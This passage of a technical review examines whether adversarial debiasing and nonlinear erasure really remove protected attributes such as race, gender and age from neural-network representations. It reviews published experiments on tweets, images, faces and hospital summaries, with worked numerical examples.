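The remaining differences between men and women are not statistically significant. Part of the equality comes from making the model less accurate for men who earn more than $50,000, since it now wrongly predicts that 43.5% of them earn less.

Despite this success, the model still has information about sex. It receives sex as an input, and its output is still correlated with sex. According to the published counts, the debiased model labels 21.9% of men and 11.8% of women as high earners. Equalized odds permits this gap because a larger share of the men are high earners.

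An artificial example in the same paper shows that a model may even need the attribute to treat groups equally. The inputs were a group r, either 0 or 1, and a measurement u that averaged 1 higher in group 1. An ordinary model learned roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. After debiasing for demographic parity, it learned roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The second formula subtracts the group's average advantage from the measurement, which requires knowing the group.

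### What the adversary's loss measures

If the adversary reads the representation, the aim is to remove the information itself, and information theory gives an exact account of what its loss measures. The entropy H(z) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone looks at the representation. For two equally common groups it is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The conditional entropy H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has h and uses it perfectly. The difference is the mutual information, the amount that h reveals about z:

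I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

An adversary's loss splits into two parts:

L_adv = H(z | h) + gap

The gap is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of each group given h and the probabilities that the adversary assigns. It is never negative, and it is 0 only for the best possible adversary. Against that adversary, raising L_adv is the same as raising H(z | h), so the encoder really does minimise mutual information. For any other adversary, the two formulas together give only

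I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − L_adv

For example, suppose half of all biographies share one vector, and 80% of them are about women. The other half share another vector, and 80% of them are about men. The best adversary gives the more likely gender a probability of 80% and has a loss of 0.500, so the vectors contain 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 units of information about gender. An adversary that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693, which gives a lower bound of 0 on the information, and that bound holds for every representation. A loss at chance level therefore doesn't prove that the vectors contain no information about gender unless one knows that no better adversary exists.

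*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) calls it a fundamental problem that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the information the encoder keeps about the protected attribute. To force that information down, one should minimise an upper bound. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss, L_adv, either by removing information or by widening the gap between the lower bound and the true amount, and both improve the objective equally.

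The positive results in this literature assume that training reaches the optimum or comes close to it. Edwards and Storkey call it unrealistic to expect training to find the adversary's global optimum. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) shows that its adversarial objective reaches the true bound as the adversary approaches global optimality. *FairITR* (2026), which places an adversary on a hidden layer of a network that chooses medical treatments, proves that the choices are independent of the protected attribute at the global optimum of the game. Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary that predicts as well as possible. This is more plausible for their adversary than for most, because its input is one number and a label instead of a vector with hundreds of dimensions.

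### An adversary that is too small

The gap is as large as it can be for the four points from the previous section, where the product of the two numbers always identifies the group. A linear adversary does best on these points by setting its weights to zero and predicting 50% for everyone. Its prediction then does not depend on h, so the gradient it sends to the encoder is zero and does nothing to remove the group information.

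*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) found the same weakness on three standard fairness datasets. The representations mostly resisted the class of adversary used in training, but other classes could extract more information about the protected attribute. This matters when one organisation cleans the data and another uses it. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that a later user with a more powerful model may recover the attribute, and that this possibility also makes it hard for an auditor to certify the data.

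A more powerful adversary narrows the gap but can make the encoder harder to train. For an adversary that computes a weighted sum, the gradient that it sends back for one person has the size

(1 − p) × (length of the adversary's weight vector)

where p is the probability it gave to the correct group. If the adversary is 99.9% sure and right, the first factor is 0.001 and the encoder barely moves. If the adversary has learned nothing, its weights are small or random and the gradient says little about where the attribute is. Edwards and Storkey describe this balance as the key issue in training. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeded 90% and pausing the encoder when it fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

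### An encoder that keeps moving the information

Even a powerful enough adversary can fall behind, because the representation changes while the adversary learns. Ganin and Lempitsky noted that an adversary's loss measures the difference between two groups only if the adversary has been trained optimally on the current vectors. According to Gupta and colleagues, most methods train the adversary for only one or a few steps before the encoder changes again.

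In an invented example, every woman is represented by a vector e of two numbers, and every man by −e. The adversary has two weights, u, and gives "woman" a probability above 50% when u · h is positive, where h is the person's vector. There is no task, λ is 1, and the learning rate is 2. As long as u · e is 0, the adversary gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman, and the gradients of its loss are −e/2 for u and −u/2 for e. Each step therefore adds the old e to u and, because the gradient for e is reversed, subtracts the old u from e.

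| Step | Women's vector e | Adversary's weights u | u · e | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | (0, −2) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.693 |
| 3 | (−2, −2) | (2, −2) | 0 | 0.693 |

At the start, the first number encodes gender and the adversary uses the second. By step 2, the adversary has switched to the first number, but gender is now encoded in the second. The adversary's loss stays at chance level throughout, even though the vectors for men and women always differ and move further apart.

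If an engineer froze the encoder after step 2 and trained only the adversary for one more step, u would become (2, −2) and u · e would be 4. The adversary would then identify everyone correctly, with a loss of 0.018. This is why researchers train a new attacker on the frozen vectors, and why Elazar and Goldberg could recover race from tweets even though their adversary's accuracy was close to 50%.

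The starting values make the arithmetic exact. With other values and small steps, the adversary's loss in this example would swing above and below 0.693. A loss above 0.693 doesn't indicate better protection either, because someone could do better than chance by reversing the adversary's answers.

An encoder can also slow the adversary by shrinking the numbers that carry the attribute. If gender appears as +0.01 or −0.01 instead of +1 or −1, the gradient for the adversary's weight is a hundred times smaller, and each change in that weight has a hundred times less effect on its prediction. With plain gradient descent, the adversary therefore learns 10,000 times more slowly at first. Anyone who rescales the vectors can still use the information. Gupta and colleagues found that standard rescaling, a routine step before training a classifier, made the attribute very easy to predict from some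 adversarially trained representations, even for models no more complex than the original adversary.

### Why a higher λ may not help

Raising λ increases the encoder's reward for hiding the attribute, but it does not make the adversary better at finding it. It can also make the adversary's loss outweigh the task loss. With two equally common task labels, going from guessing to perfect prediction lowers the task loss by at most 0.693. At λ = 5, the encoder gains as much by raising the adversary's loss by 0.14. The adversary's loss also has no upper limit. An adversary that gives the correct group a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, so the encoder can gain a lot by swapping the two groups' vectors faster than the adversary can adapt.

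Elazar and Goldberg tried values of λ between 0.5 and 5. Above 5, training became extremely unstable and accuracy on the main task did not rise above 50%. Zhang and colleagues also found the method "often touchy", because poor settings quickly made training diverge. Their first models tended to get stuck closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Increasing α with the square root of the number of training steps while lowering the predictor's learning rate helped.

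Adversarial training can fail even on a small problem that has a near-perfect solution. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, drew points from clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3) for one group and around (−3, −3) and (3, −3) for the other. The task was to predict whether a point's two coordinates had the same sign. An encoder that knows the group can solve this by reversing both signs for every point in the second group. The two groups then overlap completely, and the sign of the first coordinate gives the right label for nearly every point. The researchers ran adversarial training from 100 random starts. The results varied widely, and the training rarely hid the group.

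*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) presents an algorithm that dampens the interaction between encoder and adversary to make training more stable. But the paper warns that a strong adversary may still find bias that a weak one missed. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) still lists instability and sensitivity to the adversary's capacity as problems with adversarial debiasing.

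### When removal damages the task

Besides missing the attribute, a classifier trained to detect it can pick up features that belong to the task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under conditions that seem ideal.

The first assumption is that the representation is frozen, and that some of its numbers describe only the task and others only the attribute. The second is that a linear classifier can predict the attribute perfectly from the attribute's numbers alone. The third is that the classifier maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest point. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough. The last assumption is that the task's numbers also predict the attribute for the people nearest to the boundary of a classifier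 that uses only the attribute's numbers.

Suppose each person has a profession number, positive for nurses, and a gender number, positive for women. There are four people (an invented example):

| Person | Original vector | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

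Half of the nurses and half of the surgeons are women, so the profession label doesn't predict gender. A classifier that uses only the gender number is always right, with a margin of 1. But the two people nearest to its boundary are the female nurse and the male surgeon, and between these two, profession does predict gender. Giving the two numbers equal weight increases the margin to √2 ≈ 1.41, so training tends toward a gender classifier that also uses profession.

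The last column shows one round of INLP with that classifier. Before this round, a profession classifier that used only the first number was fair and always right. Now the first number is 0 for two of the four people, so the profession classifier cannot distinguish the nurse from the other person. For the remaining two, the first number now depends on both profession and gender. Removing the difference between the average vectors of women and men, which is (0, 4), would not have changed the profession numbers, so the damage here comes from the trained classifier that INLP used.

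This theorem about damage to task features applies to projection. Kumar and colleagues proved a different result for adversarial training, using a linear layer on top of the frozen representation as the encoder. Under similar assumptions, for any encoder that removes the attribute completely, there is another that keeps some of it, leaves the adversary with the same accuracy and gives the task a larger margin. Under further conditions on the points nearest the boundaries, the second encoder also scores better on the combined objective. Training can therefore produce an encoder that keeps some of the attribute even when the task does not need it.

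Real encoders are rarely frozen or linear, so the researchers also ran experiments without these assumptions. They used the two collections of tweets, an artificial text dataset, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the attribute is the presence of negation words like "never". They varied how often the task label and the attribute matched, from half the time to always. To measure how much a classifier depended on the attribute, they compared its accuracy on examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without a negation word, with the accuracy of a classifier trained on data where the attribute never varies.

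On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced this dependence but left it well above zero. On the other three datasets, it did not reduce the dependence significantly. This failure could not be detected from the adversary's accuracy. If the label and the attribute match 80% of the time, an adversary can reach 80% accuracy from the task features alone, so that score is the same whether or not the encoder has removed the attribute.

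They also applied the methods to classifiers that did not use the attribute, which a sound method should leave unchanged. INLP eventually reduced MultiNLI accuracy to chance whenever the label and the attribute were correlated. Adversarial training made a MultiNLI classifier that had not used negation words start to depend on them.

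## Whether adversarial debiasing removes the information

An adversary's accuracy can fall to chance while the attribute stays in the representation, so researchers test adversarial debiasing by freezing the trained network and training a new attacker to predict the attribute from its vectors. Elazar and Goldberg did this in 2018 with the two collections of tweets, and much of the later work responds to their results.

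### A new attacker on frozen vectors

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was an LSTM, a network that updates a single vector as it reads a tweet word by word. The final vector went to a task classifier and to an adversary, each with one hidden layer. After training, an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary learned to predict race, gender or age from the frozen vectors. It trained on the same tweets as the adversary, which Elazar and Goldberg call the worst case for an attacker because the encoder had learned to hide the attribute in those tweets.

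In the sentiment network, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to about 50% early on and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, but the new attacker reached 56.0% on the same 10,000 or so held-out tweets. Random guessing on that many tweets would score between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time, so luck does not explain the result. On 166,000 further tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was 59.7%. This figure is more relevant in practice because a deployed network mostly processes new text.

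### From accuracy to bits

These accuracies can be converted into a minimum amount of information. Finding out which of two equally common groups someone belongs to takes 1 bit. If an attacker is right with probability a, the uncertainty that remains after its guess is at most the binary entropy

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

The vectors must therefore contain at least 1 − H(a) bits about the attribute. At 64.5% accuracy this minimum is about 0.06 bits, and at 56.0% it is about 0.01. The table gives the minimum for all four of Elazar and Goldberg's main experiments.

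| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversary | Attacker's accuracy with adversary | Minimum bits | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.062 → 0.010 | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.138 → 0.050 | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.030 → 0.021 | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.026 → 0.015 | 74.7% → 72.5% |

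The adversary reduced leakage in every row and removed it in none. For gender, it made little difference.

For small leakages, the minimum is roughly proportional to the square of the leakage. In the first row, leakage fell by 59%, from 14.5 points to 6.0, while the minimum fell by 83%. The true amount of information can be well above the minimum, so we can't tell from the 83% fall how much the adversary removed. For example, if the vectors revealed race with certainty for 12% of tweets and revealed nothing about the rest, the best possible attacker would be right about 56% of tweets, the 12% plus half of the other 88%. The vectors would contain 0.12 bits, more than eleven times the minimum.

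The leakage in the tweets was uneven. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained ten attackers. In 946 tweets, at least nine of the ten attackers agreed on the author's race, and they were right about 776, or 82%. Ten attackers guessing independently would agree that closely on only about 215 tweets in 10,000. Some of the tweets they got right contained dialect spellings such as "Naw". For people who write like this, the debiasing gave much less protection than an average accuracy of 56% suggests.

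### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to close the gap between adversary and attacker. Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not help with race in the sentiment network, and it helped only erratically with gender and age. With 500 units, the attacker's accuracy on age fell to 54.3%, but with 5,000 it was 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. Changing λ, the weight of the adversary's loss, did not help with race either. For age, the attacker's accuracy was lowest at λ = 5, where it was 53.2%, but accuracy on the mention task dropped to 69.0%.

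Several adversaries used at once, each with different starting weights, might detect different traces of the attribute. With one adversary, the attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. Using two raised this to 57.4%, but using five lowered it to 54.8%. With five, the network's accuracy on sentiment stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task. Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it more layers and combining the successful changes brought no further improvement. The lowest of these figures also somewhat understate how well an attacker can do, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to be low partly by chance.

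In real data, the attribute usually correlates with the task. To imitate this, the researchers kept happy and unhappy tweets equally common but made one racial group much more common among the happy tweets and the other among the unhappy ones. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data so that it could not predict race well from sentiment alone. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% when the model was trained without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Every larger adversary, and every other value of λ at which the model still learned the task, left more leakage. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%, which implies that at least 0.02 bits of information about race remained. They also lowered accuracy on sentiment from 79.5% to 71.5%.

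To find out which part of the encoder leaked the information, Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of one network with the LSTM of another. The attacker's accuracy was 67.8% with debiased word vectors and an ordinary LSTM, but 59.3% with ordinary word vectors and a debiased LSTM. Most of the leakage therefore came from the LSTM, which combines the words. The word vectors also contributed, perhaps because rare words don't occur often enough for the adversary to change their vectors much. In support of this, tweets on which the attackers consistently agreed contained rarer words than tweets on which they were split.

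Another possible explanation was that the encoder had memorised its training tweets and learned to hide race, gender and age only in those. If so, an attacker trained on 90% of those tweets should score no better than chance (50%) on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attributes were readable even in the training tweets.

### The test on new authors

A year later, Elazar and other researchers questioned part of this evidence. The PAN16 collection, which provided the gender and age labels, has few users but many tweets from each. Splitting the tweets at random can put the same person's tweets in both the training and the test data. If one man in his forties keeps tweeting about the same football club, an attacker can learn that the club's name means "male, 35 or over" and be right about his other tweets, even if the name reveals little about other men his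 age.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the PAN16 experiments and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They also applied the trained attackers to text from other sources. All the test sets were balanced, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
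|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors from PAN16 | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| 100 other Twitter users | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another set of labelled tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the network's decisions about new people. They also showed 28 people ten of the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writers' gender most confidently. Their ratings did not differ significantly between tweets by men and by women. After adversarial training, all 37 tweets that the attackers labelled most confidently were by men.

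### How far this undermines the earlier result

The criticism of the random split is sound, so the original figures of 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age probably overstate how well an attacker could infer these traits for people outside its training data. The criticism is weaker for race, which Barrett and colleagues did not test. The race labels came from a corpus with 2.8 million users, where recognising individuals should help an attacker much less, and the attacker did better on new tweets than on the original test set.

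The results on blogs and hotel reviews are harder to interpret, because Barrett and colleagues moved attackers trained on tweets to the new text without retraining them. An attacker can fail there because the vectors no longer contain the attribute or because they encode it differently. Barrett and colleagues give the example of "bling", which might suggest one age range in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. An attacker trained on the accessory reviews would misjudge the film reviews, but someone with a few thousand labelled film reviews could train a new attacker that got them right. Leakage, under the 2018 paper's definition, depends on whether any attacker can recover the attribute.

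The results without an adversary support the same conclusion. When nobody had tried to remove age from the network, the attacker was correct on 67.9% of the tweets by new PAN16 authors but only about 51% of the blogs and reviews. A score near 50% on blogs and reviews is therefore not evidence that debiasing worked. The 67.9% also seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the leakage did not generalise even to new samples from the same domain, since age leakage before debiasing clearly did extend to new authors in the same collection. The exact figure is uncertain, though, because those 10,000 tweets may not come from many people.

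Barrett and colleagues describe their results as "orthogonal" to the main contribution of the 2018 paper, that adversarial debiasing does not always remove bias, and they do not claim to have vindicated the method. Their figures for new PAN16 authors support that paper. Adversarial training cut leakage by 14 points for age and 3 for gender, though the attackers still did slightly but significantly better than chance. Neither paper tests an attacker trained on labelled vectors from one set of new authors on a different set of new authors.

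### Gender in photographs

Experiments on images can show whether the problem is limited to tweets. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise objects in photographs from the COCO collection and actions in photographs from imSitu. They then trained attackers to predict whether the person in the picture was a man or a woman, using only the scores the network gave each object or action. The attackers' data contained equal numbers of men and women.

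Some of this leakage is unavoidable if the network labels images correctly. In COCO, plates appear more often with women, so correctly reporting a plate gives a clue to gender. An attacker given only the correct labels guessed gender correctly 67.7% of the time on COCO and 68.3% on imSitu. Wang and colleagues discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and women, which lowered these figures to 53.2% and 54.0%. But an attacker could still guess gender from the outputs of networks trained on the balanced images 63.2% and 74.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that the networks relied on unlabelled things in the images. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and also appear more often with women, a network that treats children as a sign of cooking will give images of women higher scores for cooking.

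They then attached an adversary to the last convolutional layer, the final one that processes the image as a grid. Task performance in the table is the F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels that a network finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

| Training | COCO: gender predicted | COCO: task F1 | imSitu: gender predicted | imSitu: task F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.5% | 53.8 | 76.9% | 40.1 |
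| Balanced data | 63.2% | 42.9 | 74.8% | 33.9 |
| Adversary | 64.9% | 52.5 | 62.7% | 37.9 |
| Balanced data and adversary | 54.9% | 39.0 | 57.5% | 30.4 |
| People blacked out of the images | 64.0% | 41.8 | 63.1% | 22.8 |

The adversary reduced leakage about as much as blacking out every person did, with a small fraction of the loss in task performance. Combining it with balanced data brought the attacker close to chance on COCO, although part of the accompanying drop in F1 comes from training on about a quarter as many images.

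This is good evidence that adversarial training reduces what a network's outputs reveal, but weaker evidence about what remains in the representation. The outputs are computed from the representation, so they cannot contain more information about gender than it does, but they can contain much less. Wang and colleagues also point out that a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on leakage, even from the outputs.

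### Word vectors from a single book

Gonen and Goldberg, whose clustering test exposed the gender information that remained after projection, expected adversarial debiasing of word vectors to be just as superficial. Kenna (2021) tested this in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* by training an adversary to predict how far each word leaned towards "he" or "she" while the word vectors continued to train on their usual task.

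Before debiasing, clustering the 400 most gendered words into two groups matched their original gender lean 99.4% of the time. Projection reduced this to 88.9%, and adversarial training reduced it to 66%. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of its neighbours that originally leaned male fell from 0.88 to 0.69 after projection and to 0.43 after adversarial training.

These differences are large, but the training text was a single short book, *Metamorphosis*, with 1,312 distinct words that appear more than once. Kenna also trained the adversarial vectors for 750 more rounds than the others, which could have rearranged the neighbours by itself. The study did not train an attacker or check that the debiased vectors were still useful, so this shows that the adversary disturbed the clusters more than projection did, but not that the adversary removed gender.

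### Recovering censored attributes

An attacker may fail because it uses the wrong method. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019), Song and Shmatikov devised a stronger method called de-censoring. The attacker first trains a separate network to predict the attribute from the original images or texts, so the attribute is easy to read from that network's vectors. It then learns a transformation that takes each debiased vector and approximates the separate network's vector for the same input, and it predicts the attribute from the result. The transformation cannot add information about a new person, because its only input is the debiased vector. Any gain in accuracy therefore comes from information in that vector that the weaker attacker missed.

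The table shows five of their datasets.

| Task | Attribute | Chance | No adversary | With adversary | After de-censoring | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's mortality risk | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 84.3% → 80.2% |
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 90.4% → 90.2% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
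| Age from a tweet | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 76.2% → 58.0% |
| Score of a review | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% | 57.8% → 56.8% |

In the second row, the adversary appeared to remove almost half of the leakage about race when measured with the ordinary attacker, but de-censoring recovered more than two-thirds of what had seemed to be gone. De-censoring requires a large set of original inputs with known attributes, half the size of the training data in these experiments, so not every outsider could use it. Increasing the weight of the adversary's loss did not solve the problem, and on the faces and the reviews it made the attribute easier to predict.

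The adversary also needs training examples that vary in the attribute to be hidden. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then ran them on faces of four races. An attacker predicted race from the classifiers' internal representations with 61% to 62% accuracy, about the same as when the training data included all the races. Adversarial debiasing could not have prevented this, because race did not vary in the single-race training data.

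Debiasing one layer can leave the attribute in others. Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of a classifier that predicted gender from photographs of 500 people, then reused earlier layers to recognise the individuals. This still worked better than training a new network on the same small dataset. Censoring the first layer prevented this, but at the highest setting it also reduced the classifier's accuracy on gender by 45 percentage points.

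### Diverse adversaries

Later work tried to fix particular weaknesses of the 2018 method, such as the possibility that several adversaries may all learn to detect the attribute in the same way. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) added a penalty based on the products between the hidden features of each pair of adversaries. The penalty is zero when the two sets of features are orthogonal, so training favours adversaries that detect different traces of the attribute.

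They trained on a skewed version of the race-labelled tweets, in which 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the unhappy ones were in standard English, and tested on balanced data. With three diverse adversaries, the difference in true positive rates between the two groups fell from 31.8 percentage points to 8.4, compared with 12.0 with three ordinary adversaries. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5%, because relying on race does not help when the test data are balanced. An attacker given only the network's output predicted race with 61.1% accuracy, down from 70.1%.

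Debiasing made the network rely less on race but removed little of the information about it from the last hidden layer. A linear attacker predicted race from that layer with 85.6% accuracy before debiasing and 84.5% afterwards. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to their encoder, a large network trained earlier to predict emojis, whose weights they kept frozen. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two trainable layers above the encoder could have discarded the information. The adversaries' learning rate was a tenth of the main network's, so they may also have adapted too slowly to changes in those layers.

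### Adversarial scrubbing

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, trained the encoder itself, a version of BERT, along with a small extra network on top of it called a scrubber. An encoder that maximises the adversary's loss can succeed by making the adversary confidently wrong, so they instead maximised the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which is highest when the adversary gives every group the same probability. They also tried penalising the probability that the adversary gave to the correct group. With this penalty and only two groups, the network learned to make the adversary predict the opposite group, and a new probe could still recover the attribute.

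On the tweets, scrubbing reduced leakage about race from 31.2 percentage points above chance to 8.2, while accuracy on sentiment fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. The older method, with five adversaries, reduced leakage about race by less, from 14.5 points to 4.8. But BERT initially encoded much more about race than the LSTM did, so more remained afterward. Leakage about gender fell from 18.5 points to 0.8, and leakage about age fell from 10.1 to 4.7.

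The result for gender is among the best in this literature, but another experiment in the same paper did not reproduce it. On a subset of the same tweets with labels for both gender and age, a gender adversary reduced the probe's F1 score for gender only from 69.3 to 64.2, where 50 is chance. An age adversary lowered the gender score slightly more, to 62.6, and using both adversaries lowered it to 54.4. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the data or on the training run.

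The scrubber's output was also the only place where the attribute became hard to read. In the layer just below it, the probe's F1 score for race was still 69.7, compared with 58.2 after the scrubber. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method converges without leaking the attribute, but the proof assumes an optimal adversary.

### Tests from 2026

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) later tested adversarial training on a much larger language model in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays, with an adversary that predicted the patient's recorded race from the vector at the last position of the prompt. They balanced the test data across five racial categories, so chance is 20%. A linear probe predicted race with 20.3% accuracy and a neural network with 20.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The summaries were almost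 as good as without the adversary.

However, that vector held little information about race to begin with. In a model fine-tuned without the adversary, the same probes scored only 23.0% and 21.9%. Race was easier to predict from the average of the vectors at all positions, a common way to represent a whole document, and probes using this average still scored 27% to 33% on the debiased model. When Liu and colleagues trained an adversary on the average instead, the lowest accuracy they reached for a linear probe was 30.8%. In a separate test on gender, the vector at the last position became less predictive, but the average remained highly predictive.

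The success with race was also temporary. Liu and colleagues had saved the model at several points and chosen one where leakage on separate validation data was low. After another 800 training steps, the neural probe's score had risen back to 22.8%. A classifier could predict race from the model's written summaries with 29.9% accuracy, so the summaries revealed more than the debiased vector did. The classifier did about as well on the summaries in the original hospital records, so the text the model was learning to write already contained this information.

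Two later studies found, as the 2018 experiments did, that a separately trained attacker could recover information that the adversary used in training missed. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, worked with vectors from a face-recognition network. In one version of their method, the classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, but a separately trained attacker reached at least 62.2%. They also tested an older adversarial method, SensitiveNets, and gender could still be predicted with at least 92% accuracy at every setting they tried. The main version of TEMPER reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to near chance, but made face recognition somewhat less accurate. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the attribute during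 training, yet a simple logistic regression trained afterwards recovered a considerable amount of information about it.

Across tweets, photographs, faces and medical records, adversarial training has usually made protected attributes harder to predict, sometimes with little loss of performance on the main task. Evidence of complete removal is much rarer. The results closest to chance come from testing one layer or one vector against a few kinds of attacker and, in the hospital study, at one well-chosen moment in training. A better attacker could still recover the attribute, and the de-censoring experiments show that an ordinary one can miss a lot. The doubts about the PAN16 data weaken the original estimates for gender and age, but they don't show that an adversary removed all the information.

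## Nonlinear erasure after training

In adversarial training, the adversary often fails to keep up with the changing encoder. Engineers can avoid this problem by leaving the trained network unchanged and editing the vectors it produces. Linear methods also do this, but they only prevent linear classifiers from recovering the attribute, while nonlinear erasers aim to prevent any classifier from recovering it. Most nonlinear erasers are trained without an adversary, by reducing a measure of how strongly the vectors depend on the attribute.

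### Erasing linearly among nonlinear features

One approach adds nonlinear features to each vector and then applies a linear eraser to the extended vector. For example, a linear eraser doesn't change the four points from the section on projection, which are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in group A and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in group B. If we extend each vector (x, y) to (x, y, x², y², xy), the last number is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, so a linear eraser can delete it.

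A kernel makes this practical for long lists of features. It is a function that gives the dot product of two extended vectors without computing the extended vectors themselves. The Gaussian kernel,

k(v, w) = exp(−‖v − w‖² / 2σ²)

is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and it corresponds to infinitely many features. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* sets a linear predictor against a projection in a feature space of this kind. The edited features usually belong to no actual vector. For example, x and y cannot both be 1 if their product is 0. The method therefore trains a small network to produce ordinary vectors whose features come close to the edited ones.

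The resulting vectors resisted classifiers that used the same kernel as the eraser, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that this happens because linear erasure in a feature space stops only classifiers that are linear in that space. In the example, the eraser deletes xy but keeps x and y, so a classifier can recover xy by multiplying them.

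### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

A better test applies the kernel to the edited vectors, which are what an attacker would receive. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) does this. It considers smooth functions of the vector and functions of the attribute, and looks for pairs that rise and fall together. For the four points, the product xy and membership of group A are such a pair. HSIC adds up the squared covariances of the strongest pair, the next strongest pair that is unrelated to it, and so on. For a sample of n people, this comes to

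HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(K H L H)

The table K contains the kernel value for every pair of vectors. L contains the kernel value for every pair of attribute labels, for example 1 if two people have the same gender and 0 otherwise. H is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry, and multiplying by it subtracts the averages. The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

With two equally large groups, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between the average similarity within groups (counting each point's similarity to itself) and the average similarity between them. With the plain dot product as the similarity, both averages are 0 for the four points, so HSIC is 0 and does not detect the pattern. With a Gaussian kernel and σ² = 2, the average is 0.568 within groups and 0.368 between them, so HSIC is 0.05.

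With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent, so no classifier could then predict the attribute from the vectors better than chance. But this holds for HSIC computed over the whole population, and a sample may be too small to reveal a weak dependence.

HSIC also depends on the scale of the vectors. Dividing the four points by 10 lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.00001, even though multiplying by 10 recovers the original points. Methods that minimise HSIC therefore need to normalise the vectors first, or an eraser could lower HSIC just by shrinking them.

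### FaRM and KRaM

Two earlier nonlinear erasers measure how much storage the vectors need. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced FaRM, which uses the rate, the number of bits needed per vector to store a set of vectors with an error of about ε. For normally distributed vectors with average 0, it is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZᵀZ)

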